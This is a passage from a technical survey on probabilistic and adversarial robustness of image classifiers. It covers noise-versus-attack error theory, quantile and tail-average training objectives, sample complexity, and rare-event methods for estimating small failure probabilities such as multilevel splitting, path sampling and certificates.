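A noise test and an adversarial test both depend on where a classifier's decision boundary lies. If the boundary is flat, a tester can calculate one result from the other, and an intermediate measure adds no information for a single image. This calculation fails when the boundary is curved. In high dimensions, most tolerances give nearly the same result as the average case, and the sharp cutoff at $\rho$ makes quantile accuracy awkward to optimise and to learn.

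### From noise errors to adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether adversarial examples are surprisingly close to ordinary images, given how often classifiers fail under random noise. They began with a flat boundary at a distance $r$ from a correctly classified image. Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a normal random variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The failure probability $p$ is the chance that it exceeds $r$, so

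$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $p$.

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise scale $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the failure probability is 1%. The nearest error is then at a distance of 0.23. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixel values $d$, but the length of the noise does, and is typically $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With three pixel values, the noise has a length of about 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it has a length of 5.54, about 24 times that distance.

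For flat boundaries, adversarial accuracy is therefore a kind of quantile accuracy. An image withstands every change of length up to $\varepsilon$ exactly when its failure probability is below $1-\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$. At a noise scale of 0.1, an adversarial limit of 0.23 is equivalent to a tolerance of 1%, and a limit of 0.5 to a tolerance of three in ten million.

Across a test set the measures still differ, because average accuracy doesn't show how the distances are distributed. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise of scale 0.1 and found that about 40% of test images had a failure probability of at least one in a thousand under the same noise, so the network's quantile accuracy at that tolerance was about 60%. By comparison, networks they trained and tested at scales of 0.075 and 0.15 had average accuracies of 90.4% and 77.5%.

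Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the researchers checked how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the noise scale that caused 1% errors, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. They tested ordinary and noise-trained networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They also tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. PGD can miss the nearest error, so some of the true distances may be shorter.

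These results suggest that failures under noise and under attack share a cause, the regions of input space where the classifier makes errors. A noise test measures how much of an image's neighbourhood these regions occupy, and an attack measures how close they are to the image. Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as one would expect given the errors under noise. Their training experiments support this conclusion. Adversarial training raised the noise scale at which errors reached 1%, and noise training increased the distance to the nearest error, though each method had more effect on the quantity it targeted.

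By contrast, Robey and colleagues' noise-trained network did no better than an ordinary one under PGD, probably because it was trained with much less noise. Uniform noise within 8/255 has a standard deviation of 0.018 per pixel, while Ford and colleagues trained with standard deviations of up to 0.4. By the flat-boundary formula, a 1% error rate at a standard deviation of 0.018 corresponds to a distance of only 0.042 from the boundary.

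The shared cause does not cover every kind of corruption. At the strongest setting of a test that lowers contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55.3% accurate, against 85.7% for an ordinary one. In the thickest simulated fog, the figures were 44.2% and 76.6%. Fog and low contrast change all the pixels in a coordinated way, and robustness to independent pixel noise implies nothing about robustness to these changes.

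### Where curvature breaks the link

Part of the argument holds for error regions of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a region with a flat boundary is further from the typical noisy sample than any other region of the same probability. So if the failure probability $p$ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies of an image lie within $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$ of an error. Ford and colleagues found that their networks were already close to this limit, so errors can be moved much further from noisy images only by reducing the error rate under noise.

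The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the original image. If a classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond, noise of scale 0.1 pushes the image past that distance 1% of the time, the same failure probability as in the earlier example. A typical noisy copy is 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the nearest error to the original image is 5.71 away instead of 0.23. Conversely, a thin spike of the wrong class may reach almost to the image but take up so little space that random noise practically never hits it.

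Real networks depart less from the formula. In one ImageNet example, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula puts the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any class found a much closer error, at 0.024, which the network classified as an indri, a kind of lemur.

Of the networks Ford and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the adversarially trained one deviated most from the formula, and its errors were further away than predicted. An adversarially trained network for MNIST, a set of black-and-white handwritten digits, was a stronger exception. It had learned to round each pixel to black or white, which erases small changes but does not help against large ones. Its accuracy under Gaussian noise of scale 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary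 network. Under pepper noise, which overwrites random pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. For this network, adversarial training improved worst-case performance within its small perturbation set but reduced average performance under larger noise.

Curvature can also let a classifier use a better cue. To tell vertical from horizontal lines, a linear classifier has to rely on a faint difference in brightness. Fawzi and colleagues showed that on four-pixel images a quadratic classifier, whose boundary is curved, can use the line's direction instead. Both classifiers are perfectly accurate, but an attacker has to alter the line visibly to change the quadratic classifier's answer.

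Ford and colleagues proposed noise accuracy as a check on new defences, because hiding gradients from an attack does not inflate it. Several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken showed no improvement under Gaussian noise. The check is useful as a warning, but the MNIST network would fail it despite being more robust within its own perturbation set.

### Two Gaussian classes

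The noise in these experiments had a much larger norm than the change an attacker needed. Robey and colleagues instead draw random perturbations from the same set that the attacker may use, which makes a large difference in high dimensions. They solve one case exactly, in which each of two classes is a spherical Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions with standard deviation 1, centred at $m$ for one class and $-m$ for the other. The attacker may use any perturbation in a ball of radius $\varepsilon < \|m\|$, and the random perturbations are uniform over that ball.

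Their result uses a distance $v_\rho$. Cut the ball with a flat slice so that the smaller piece, a spherical cap, contains a fraction $\rho$ of the volume. Then $v_\rho$ is the distance from the centre of the ball to the cut. For a linear classifier, a correctly classified input passes the test at tolerance $\rho$ if it is at least $v_\rho$ from the boundary. At $\rho=0$ this distance is the whole radius, and at $\rho=1/2$ it is zero. The linear classifier with the best quantile accuracy is

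$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(x^{\top}m\Big(1-\frac{v_\rho}{\|m\|}\Big)-\frac{q}{2}\Big),\qquad q=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of inputs that belong to the class centred at $m$. Apart from the factor in brackets, this is the classifier with the best clean accuracy. The factor moves each class centre towards the other by $v_\rho$. If one class is rarer, the boundary shifts towards its centre and gives the common class more room. If the classes are equally common, $q$ is zero and the factor never changes the sign. The same classifier is then optimal for clean accuracy, for adversarial accuracy and for every tolerance in between, and only its score depends on the measure.

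For a fixed tolerance above zero and a large number of dimensions,

$$v_\rho\approx\frac{\varepsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt d}$$

so $v_\rho$ shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added. The error rate at tolerance $\rho$ then approaches the lowest possible clean error rate, with a gap proportional to $1/\sqrt d$. At $\rho=0$ the gap doesn't shrink. Robey and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression.

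The table gives values for 3,072 dimensions, two equally common classes, $\|m\|=2$ and a perturbation radius of 1. All the accuracies are for the same classifier.

| Tolerance $\rho$ | $v_\rho$ as a share of the radius | Share of inputs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (equals clean accuracy here) | 0% | 97.7% |
| 1% | 4.2% | 97.5% |
| One in a million | 8.6% | 97.2% |
| One in a billion | 10.8% | 97.1% |
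| About $10^{-194}$ | 50% | 93.3% |
| 0 (adversarial accuracy) | 100% | 84.1% |

Robey and colleagues call the result "a blessing of high dimensions". A classifier can resist 99% of perturbations, or even all but one in a billion, with almost no loss of accuracy. In their view, the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes entirely from a tiny set of perturbations that adversarial training requires the classifier to resist.

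The same numbers could also mean that the penalty disappears because the test has become almost an average-case test. At a tolerance of 1%, an input passes even if the boundary is only 4% of the attacker's range away. The tolerance has to fall below $10^{-190}$ before the test covers half of that range. In theory, the quantile measure covers everything between average-case and worst-case robustness, but in this example every tolerance anyone would use is close to the average case.

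Both readings are correct, and the choice between them depends on the purpose. Random noise in a high-dimensional ball moves an input very little towards any one flat boundary, so someone who expects only such noise faces little risk and has to give up little to be robust. Against an attacker, protection from 99% of perturbations leaves 96% of the range uncovered. To make a 1% tolerance as strict as the adversarial test, the tester would have to draw noise from a ball about 24 times as large, which agrees with the ratio in Ford and colleagues' example.

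The collapse also requires many independent dimensions. If the perturbations have only two, such as brightness and contrast, a cap containing 1% of the disc's area starts at 93% of the radius, so a tolerance of 1% is nearly a worst-case test. The usual CIFAR-10 set, which limits each pixel separately, can behave either way. A tolerance of 1% covers 2.4% of the distance that the worst perturbation can move an image towards a flat boundary if the boundary depends equally on all 3,072 pixel values, but 98% if it depends on only one. Quantile accuracy is therefore more likely to be an intermediate measure for changes with a few controls than for independent pixel noise.

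### When a misclassified input costs nothing

Robey and colleagues considered only linear classifiers in this analysis. When the boundary can take any shape, the training objective is flawed because it can count misclassified inputs as robust. Bungert and colleagues give an example with one red point and one blue point. The classifier labels the surroundings of both points correctly, except for a thin red spike that reaches the blue point but is too small to exceed the tolerance. It therefore has zero loss even though it misclassifies the blue point and its clean accuracy is 50%. A classifier without the spike has 100% clean accuracy and also zero loss, so the objective does not favor it. In principle, a classifier could be wrong on every unperturbed input and still be optimal.

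Adversarial training does not have this problem, because the original image is itself in the perturbation set. An adversarial error is either an ordinary mistake or a correctly classified input that an attacker can push across the boundary. The repaired objective of Bungert and colleagues, which counts every misclassified input as a failure, keeps this division and relaxes only its second part:

$$\underbrace{\Pr\big[h(x)\neq y\big]}_{\text{standard risk}}+\underbrace{\Pr\big[h(x)=y\ \text{and}\ p(x)>\rho\big]}_{\text{probabilistic perimeter}}$$

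A spike that stops just short of the blue point still incurs no penalty if it is thin enough. The repair therefore penalizes mistakes on the data points but not adversarial examples in thin regions beside them, which a tolerance is meant to ignore.

The second term is called a perimeter because only inputs near the decision boundary contribute to it. Bungert and colleagues proved that, for a smooth boundary, the term divided by the perturbation radius approaches a weighted length of the boundary, or a weighted area in higher dimensions, as the radius shrinks. The weight is greater where data are dense, so minimising the objective favours short boundaries that avoid regions dense with data. Adversarial training has the same limit up to a constant factor, at least when the random perturbations are equally likely in all directions.

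For uniform noise in a ball, this constant is $v_\rho/\varepsilon$, the quantity in the second column of the table. With 3,072 dimensions and a tolerance of 1%, the probabilistic objective penalises the boundary about 4% as strongly as adversarial training does. At tolerances of one half or more, the penalty disappears. As in the Gaussian example, the tolerance mainly changes the strength of the penalty, not its form, when perturbations are small. However, Bungert and colleagues did not prove that the best classifiers under the two objectives also become alike as the radius shrinks.

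### Why the tail average has minimisers

A training objective should have a minimiser, a classifier that reaches the lowest possible value. Otherwise a better classifier always exists, and the improvements may come from ever finer, meaningless patterns. Bungert and colleagues proved that minimisers exist for both the original and repaired versions of the tail average of the errors, but could not prove it for quantile accuracy, which uses a hard threshold.

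The difference comes from how each objective treats a partial failure. For errors, the tail average is the ramp $\min(p/\rho,1)$, which has no jump.

Suppose the neighbourhoods of a red and a blue data point overlap, the overlap makes up 10% of each neighbourhood, and the tolerance is 9%. If the classifier gives half of the overlap to each class, both points have a failure probability of 5% and the threshold loss is zero. Any pattern of stripes that splits the overlap evenly does equally well, however fine the stripes are. As they get finer, the pattern approaches an even mixture of red and blue, which no longer gives each input a single label. Using a single cutoff to turn the mixture back into a classifier that does so assigns the entire overlap to one class. The data point of the other class then has a failure probability of 10%, which exceeds the tolerance.

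In this example, each of the striped patterns is a minimiser. But the usual proof that minimisers exist takes a sequence of better and better classifiers and shows that its limit is optimal, which fails here because the limit isn't a classifier. It is not known whether the threshold objective has minimisers in general.

Under the ramp, an even split gives each point a loss of $5/9$, for a total of 1.11. Giving the whole overlap to one class gives the other class's point a loss of 1 and its own point a loss of 0. This is better than any even mixture, however fine. The proof generalises this by first finding an optimal "soft" classifier, which may give each point a value between 0 and 1. Because the ramp never gets steeper, cutting the soft classifier at a random level gives a loss that is, on average, no higher than the soft classifier's own, so almost every cut gives an optimal ordinary classifier.

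The missing proof matters less for neural networks, which are already soft classifiers because they output class probabilities. For networks with bounded weights, Bungert and colleagues proved that minimisers exist even with the hard threshold, provided the objective uses the soft outputs. The argument requires this bound because a network with growing weights can approach a sharp jump that no network with finite weights produces.

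### In what sense the models reach the worst case

Using the ramp, Bungert and colleagues also showed that the lowest achievable loss approaches the lowest achievable adversarial loss as $\rho$ goes to zero, if the learner may choose any classifier and the perturbations are uniform over a ball. This holds for both the original and the repaired objectives.

An example with three points on a line shows that the classifiers that reach these values need not approach each other. The left point has 40% of the data and the middle point 20%, and both belong to class 0. The right point has the remaining 40% and belongs to class 1. The left and middle points are within perturbation range of each other, and the neighbourhoods of the middle and right points overlap. No classifier can protect all three points, and the best adversarial loss is 20%, reached by leaving only the middle point unprotected.

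Another classifier protects the neighbourhoods of the left and right points but assigns the exact position of the middle point to class 1. Uniform noise around the left point has zero probability of landing on that position, so the limiting probabilistic loss is also 20%, which is optimal. But an attacker can move the left point exactly there, so the adversarial loss is 60%. Two classifiers with the same limiting probabilistic loss can therefore differ by 40 percentage points in adversarial loss.

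Bungert and colleagues avoid the discrepancy by changing the perturbation distribution. If half of the random draws come from uniform noise and half from real data within the ball, the middle point's position has positive probability. Then a limit of optimal probabilistic classifiers is also optimal for adversarial accuracy, ignoring differences at points that neither the data nor the noise can reach. Only the repaired objective also becomes ordinary error at the other end, so only it connects ordinary training with adversarial training. Even then, the worst-case end depends on which perturbations the distribution includes.

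### Learning from a limited number of examples

All these results assume that the learner knows the data distribution. In practice it has only a finite sample, and a classifier that is robust on the training examples may not be robust on new ones. Learning theory studies how many examples are enough for a given class of candidate classifiers. The usual measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its members can assign every possible combination of labels. For ordinary accuracy, learning is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite. In proper learning, the learner must also return a member of the class, as it does when it trains a network of fixed design.

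Robey and colleagues proved that probabilistic robustness can need far fewer examples than adversarial robustness. For a tolerance of 1%, their construction uses eight images that are far apart and 256 classifiers, one for every subset of the eight. Each classifier has a tiny error region near every image in its subset and none near the others. An adversarial test detects every region, so the classifiers produce all 256 combinations of passes and failures, and telling them apart takes more data. At tolerances from 1% to 99%, the regions are too small to count as failures, and the number of examples needed is the same as for ordinary learning. Using smaller regions and more images can make the difference arbitrarily large.

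In this example, all 256 classifiers get the same result on every input under the tolerance. Learning takes few training examples because it doesn't matter which classifier the learner picks, so we can infer little from the proof about a class whose members differ in probabilistic robustness.

Raman and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion about the same loss. For every tolerance below 100%, they constructed a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner can learn. The construction needs only perturbations drawn uniformly from an ordinary ball. For any number of training examples, there is such a class and a data distribution on which one member of the class has zero loss, but a proper learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of returning a classifier with a loss above one eighth.

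Their construction also uses tiny error regions, but adds a common region near each of the chosen images where every classifier errs. This common region takes up exactly the fraction $\rho$ of the neighbourhood, which is all the error the test tolerates, so any further error region, however small, turns a pass into a failure. The tiny regions therefore matter as much as they do in an adversarial test.

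The two theorems are compatible because each shows only that some class has the stated property. In the class of Robey and colleagues, all failure probabilities are far from the tolerance $\rho$. Raman and colleagues set them exactly at $\rho$ or just above it, so all their classifiers would pass on the chosen images if the tolerance were slightly higher. How hard the loss is to learn therefore depends on how many inputs have failure probabilities close to $\rho$, and neither proof establishes how common such inputs are for real networks.

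Raman and colleagues offer several relaxations for which a finite VC dimension is enough. The simplest replaces the threshold with a loss that has a limited slope, such as the ramp. A learner can then minimise the average loss over the training examples without using classifiers outside the class. The number of examples sufficient for this grows with the square of the slope. At a tolerance of 1%, the ramp is 100 times as steep as the average-case loss, so that number is about 10,000 times as large. The tail average of the errors is thus easier to learn as well as easier to minimise, but its guarantee weakens quickly as the test gets stricter.

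Another relaxation keeps the threshold but changes what the learner's loss is compared with. The learner trains at a stricter tolerance $\rho^*$, and its loss at tolerance $\rho$ must be close to the best loss that any member of the class achieves at $\rho^*$. The number of examples that suffices grows with $1/(\rho-\rho^*)^2$, so it is large when the two tolerances are close.

The learner can also minimise the adversarial loss on its training examples. With enough examples, its probabilistic loss on new inputs is at most slightly higher than the best adversarial loss in the class, whatever distribution the tester later places on the perturbation set. This guarantee is useful when nobody knows the distribution in advance. But the best adversarial loss may be much higher than the best probabilistic loss, in which case the guarantee is weak.

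These figures are upper bounds for the hardest data distribution, and they don't predict how many photographs a particular network needs. Generalisation is difficult in practice even in the average case, where the theory is most favourable. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on Gaussian noise of scale 0.15, it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

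## Estimating small failure probabilities

A tester has to estimate an input's failure probability from a limited number of runs of the network, whereas theorems about intermediate measures can treat it as known. A stricter tolerance requires more runs, so researchers have borrowed rare-event methods from statistics and physics, and bounds from formal verification. All these methods require choosing a perturbation distribution, and the result depends more on that choice as the failure probability gets smaller.

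### Plain sampling

Suppose a tester draws $n$ random perturbations of an image and the network classifies all of them correctly. If the failure probability is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which a run without failures is still 5% likely is

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ draws produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the failure probability is at most about $3/n$. Showing that it is at most 1% takes 299 draws without a failure. Showing that it is at most one in a million takes about three million draws for each image, or 30 billion for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.

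*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) recommends the exact binomial test for this purpose, which extends the rule to runs with some failures. If one draw fails, the tester needs about 470 draws in total to show that the failure probability is within a 1% tolerance. Mu and Lim argue that the 100 draws per image that Robey and colleagues used are too few to give reliable results near the tolerance. With 100 draws and a tolerance of 1%, an image passes if at most one draw fails. An image with a failure probability of 2% passes 40% of the time, and an image with a failure probability of 0.5% fails the test 9% of the time.

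Estimating the average failure probability takes far fewer draws, because the tester can pool the draws from all images. If 300 draws on each of 10,000 images produce no failure, the average failure probability over those images is at most one in a million. But the same three million draws only show that each image's own failure probability is below 1%. Quantile accuracy depends on these individual probabilities, so the tester can't pool draws to estimate it.

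Estimating a probability takes more samples than bounding it. *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (2023) notes that the number of samples needed for a fixed accuracy is inversely proportional to the probability. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million samples if the failure probability is one in a million.

### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues adapted multilevel splitting, a method from 1951 that replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones, to neural networks. The method needs a measure of how close the network is to failing. For image classifiers, they used the highest score of any other class minus the score of the class predicted for the unperturbed image. This difference is negative while the prediction stays the same, and the network fails once it reaches zero.

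1. Draw 10,000 perturbations at random and compute the score of each.
2. Set the first level at the value that the top tenth of the scores reach. A random perturbation then has a probability of about 0.1 of reaching this level.
3. Discard the other 9,000 perturbations and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move every copy by a random walk. Each step proposes a small random change, and the copy accepts it only if it stays inside the perturbation set and its score stays above the level. After enough steps, the copies have spread out over the whole region above the level.
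5. Set the next level at the value that the top tenth of the new scores reach, and repeat until the level arrives at zero.

The failure probability is the product of the conditional probabilities:

$$\Pr[s\ge 0]=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big[s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}\big]$$

Here $s$ is the score, $L_0$ is minus infinity and $L_K$ is zero. Six levels with a probability of 0.1 each give $0.1^6=10^{-6}$. A tenth of the sample passes each level, so the algorithm never has to sample a one-in-a-million event directly.

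At one in a million, splitting can have only a modest advantage over plain sampling. With 1,000 random-walk steps per copy, a setting that Webb and colleagues often used, six levels take about 60 million runs of the network. If the copies at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 7%, which plain sampling would reach with about 185 million draws. The advantage grows quickly for rarer failures, since each further factor of ten adds one level to splitting but multiplies the number of draws plain sampling needs by ten. At one in a trillion, splitting takes about 120 million runs and plain sampling nearly 100 trillion. On a small network, Webb and colleagues got similar estimates with a tenth as many perturbations or a tenth as many steps.

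If no perturbation causes a failure, the level never reaches zero and the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues stop it and report zero when the running product falls below a chosen minimum (about $10^{-109}$ in one experiment). A positive result proves that failures exist because the algorithm has found some, but a result of zero is only a statistical estimate.

Splitting was tested on a six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network is small enough for formal verification, which had shown that 172 of 500 properties had counterexamples and the other 328 had none. Splitting classified all 500 correctly, while plain sampling with 10 billion draws found no counterexamples for eight of the 172. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with plain sampling.

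On image classifiers, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to find. The largest network had about two million weights and classified images from CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Splitting took five to fifteen minutes per estimate on this network and a few minutes on smaller ones. At five minutes an image, a test set of 10,000 images would take about 35 days, which is probably one reason studies of whole test sets still rely on a few hundred plain draws.

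Webb and colleagues also followed an MNIST network through training with a method that minimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. For changes of up to 0.2, failures became rarer as training went on. For changes of up to 0.3, they started to become more common again after about 20 passes through the training data. The training method's own verifier ran out of memory at both larger limits, so it could not be used to detect these trends.

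Splitting relies on the score to guide random walks towards failures. It may miss a small pocket of errors surrounded by confident correct answers, because the score there gives the walks no guidance. Webb and colleagues advise against relying on the method where there is an effective adversary, since the nearest counterexample may lie in a region whose probability is below the chosen minimum, or even zero.

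### Path sampling

The $q$-norm of the loss is similarly hard to estimate when $q$ is large, because a few perturbations with very high losses account for nearly all of it. In the earlier example, one perturbation in a thousand has a loss of 10. A tester who draws 500 perturbations has a 61% chance of missing all of these, in which case the estimate for $q=10$ is about 1.9 instead of 5.0.

Rice and colleagues avoid this by sampling high losses more often, in a controlled way. They define a family of densities over perturbations,

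$$p_t(\delta)\propto \ell(\delta)^t\,P(\delta)$$

which are unnormalised: the right-hand side gives the relative weight of each perturbation, but the weights don't add up to one. At $t=0$ the density is the perturbation distribution itself. As $t$ rises, it shifts towards perturbations with high losses.

Call the total weight $z(t)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}[\ell(\delta)^t]$. The $q$-norm is then $z(q)^{1/q}$. Differentiating the logarithm of $z$ gives

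$$\frac{d}{dt}\log z(t)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_t}\big[\log\ell(\delta)\big]$$

and because $z(0)=1$, integrating from 0 to $q$ and dividing by $q$ gives

$$\log\|\ell\|_q=\frac{1}{q}\int_0^q\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_t}\big[\log\ell(\delta)\big]\,dt$$

The logarithm of the $q$-norm is therefore the average log-loss along the path from $t=0$ to $t=q$. To estimate the norm, the tester raises $t$ in equal steps, draws one perturbation at each step, and takes the geometric mean of the losses.

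The draws come from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the perturbation as a particle. The algorithm gives the particle a random push and simulates its motion for several small steps, while the gradient of the log-loss pulls it towards higher losses. If a pixel reaches the edge of its allowed range, it bounces back. The algorithm then accepts or rejects the new position at random, with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulated motion. This probability depends on the weights only through their ratio, so the unknown total cancels out. The random pushes make the particle visit perturbations in proportion to their weight, whereas PGD uses the same gradients only to increase the loss.

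Rice and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks under uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel, slightly less than 8/255. The table gives the average loss over test images, estimated by path sampling. The last column is the loss under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
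| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The standard network has a lower loss than the adversarially trained one at $q=1$ but a higher loss at $q=10$. The noise-trained network still has a lower loss than the adversarially trained one at $q=10$ but no longer does at $q=100$. Which network is most robust therefore depends on $q$, and no practical requirement determines whether an engineer should use 10 or 100.

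The ranking also depends on the estimator. With 500 plain draws per image, the noise-trained network appears slightly better than the adversarially trained one even at $q=1000$, at 0.756 against 0.761. Path sampling, with 50 samples of ten gradient steps each, gives 3.140 for the noise-trained network and 0.796 for the adversarially trained one, so a tester who used plain sampling would have picked the wrong network.

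Even at $q=1000$, the standard network's loss is little more than a quarter of its loss under attack. If one image had exactly these values, losses of 10 or more would make up less than $10^{-300}$ of its perturbation set. Path sampling may also cause some of the gap, since 50 samples may not reach the highest losses.

The gap is much smaller for rotations and crops. Rice and colleagues allowed horizontal flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees either way, scale changes of up to 10%, and crops of up to four pixels in each direction. They had no gradients for these changes, so they used a random walk instead of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On 1,000 test images, the standard network's loss rose from 0.444 at $q=1$ to 2.450 at $q=10$ and 4.889 at $q=1000$, which is 87% of the highest loss found (5.625). A network trained on random transformations had a loss of 0.186 at $q=1$ and 1.711 at $q=1000$,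 and its highest loss found was 2.021.

These transformations have only five parameters, so random draws cover them far better than they cover 3,072 pixel values. Plain sampling with 500 draws already gave 3.865 for the standard network at $q=1000$. Path sampling did better partly because it took 20 random-walk steps for each of its 500 samples. The highest loss came from the same random walk rather than a separate attack, so the true worst case may be higher. Still, the result fits the theory that intermediate measures differ most usefully from the average when the transformations have few parameters.

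Rice and colleagues also trained MNIST networks to minimise the $q$-norm directly. Plain sampling with 50 draws per image gave nearly identical networks for $q=10$, 100 and 1000, presumably because so few draws almost never include the highest losses. Training at $q=1000$ with path sampling and a similar budget gave a $q=1000$ loss of 0.684, compared with 1.268 for plain sampling and 0.187 for adversarial training. The path-sampling network had a lower $q=1$ loss than the adversarially trained one, 0.024 against 0.039. Path sampling was therefore a compromise between plain sampling and adversarial training, but it was too slow to test properly on CIFAR-10.

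### Certificates for a probability

Sampling always leaves some chance of error. A certificate instead uses the network's weights to prove that the failure probability is below some number. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) derived an early certificate of this kind from worst-case verifiers.

For each rival class, such a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the rival's. The bound is a linear function of the pixels, with weights $A$, and holds everywhere in the perturbation set. Let $\mu$ be its value at the unperturbed image. Changing each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower the bound by at most $\varepsilon\|A\|_1$, where $\|A\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If $\mu$ is larger than this amount, no allowed change can make the rival win.

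Random changes to different pixels partly cancel, so a smaller $\mu$ is enough for a guarantee under noise. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, symmetric and never larger than $\varepsilon$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr[\text{rival wins}]\le\exp\Big(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\,\varepsilon^2\,\|A\|_2^2}\Big)$$

where $\|A\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a probability of at most 0.01%, $\mu$ must be at least $4.3\,\varepsilon\|A\|_2$. If all 3,072 weights of a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, this is 13 times less than the worst-case certificate requires.

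The measured gains were much smaller. For an MNIST network with only 20 neurons per layer, the largest noise that Weng and colleagues could certify with a 99.99% guarantee was 78.9% larger than the worst-case limit. For standard CIFAR-10 networks, it was between 1.6% and 15.8% larger. The best CIFAR-10 limit was 0.00264 per pixel, about a twelfth of 8/255, and reducing the guarantee to 5% raised that limit only to 0.00265. The linear bound, rather than the noise, probably limits the certificate, because the bound has to stay below the margin throughout the perturbation set and becomes looser as the set grows.

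The 99.99% is a probability under the assumed noise, for one rival class. Covering all nine rivals on CIFAR-10 reduces it to 99.91%. Weng and colleagues also give an approximate version for Gaussian noise. They set the standard deviation to at most a third of $\varepsilon$, so that a pixel stays within its range 99.7% of the time. But if the noise is independent across pixels and has the largest allowed standard deviation, only about 12% of draws keep all 784 pixels of an MNIST image in range, and the linear bound is not guaranteed to hold for the rest.

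*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides up the input space to find regions where the network is certainly safe or certainly unsafe. The probability of the safe regions is a lower bound on the probability of safe behaviour, and one minus the probability of the unsafe regions is an upper bound. Samples near the safety boundary guide the division, and further splitting narrows the gap between the bounds. The bounds are guaranteed and have no sampling error, but they hold only for the distribution that the user supplies.

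These certificates concern one image, or one region, at a time. Proofs about all inputs are much harder: according to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), existing verifiers for this problem handle networks of at most tens of neurons, compared with thousands for verifiers that check the surroundings of given inputs. Mu and Lim offer a statistical substitute that treats the network as a black box. They run the binomial test on every test image, with tolerance $\rho$ and an error rate of $\alpha$, and record the share $s$ of images that pass. The quantile accuracy over all inputs then lies between

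$$\frac{s-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{s}{1-\alpha}$$

For example, if 90% of images pass and $\alpha$ is 1%, the range is 88.1% to 90.9%. The range assumes that the noise is uniform, that the test images are representative of later inputs, and that each image gets enough draws for a clear result. It leaves out the sampling error in $s$, which is about one percentage point for 10,000 images.

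Mu and Lim mainly aim to measure a different quantity, the probability that the network is right on a random perturbation of a random input. They call this tower robustness, but it is the same as the average case. Their lower bound on it is the lower limit above multiplied by $1-\rho$. With their default of 10% for both $\rho$ and $\alpha$, the bound cannot exceed 73.6% even if every image passes, although stricter settings raise it. A tester can bound the average more simply by perturbing each of 10,000 test images once. With 95% confidence, the measured accuracy is then at most 1.2 percentage points above the true value.

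### The choice of perturbation distribution

A precise estimate of a failure probability can still be wrong if the tester assumed the wrong noise, and the rarer the failures, the more accurately the tester has to know the noise. For example, a tester might estimate that Gaussian noise crosses a flat decision boundary once in a million draws. If the real noise's standard deviation is 20% larger than assumed, the failure probability is 37 times as high as the estimate. The same mistake raises a failure probability of 1% only to 2.6%. This sensitivity is the main weakness of all the methods described so far, and it matters equally for the rare-event tests that engineers run on driving systems and language models.

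*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* proposes to search for the least favourable distribution in a family $\mathcal{F}$ of possible ones. For an input $x$ with label $y$, the measure is

$$\inf_{\omega\in\mathcal{F}}\ \Pr_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[h(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

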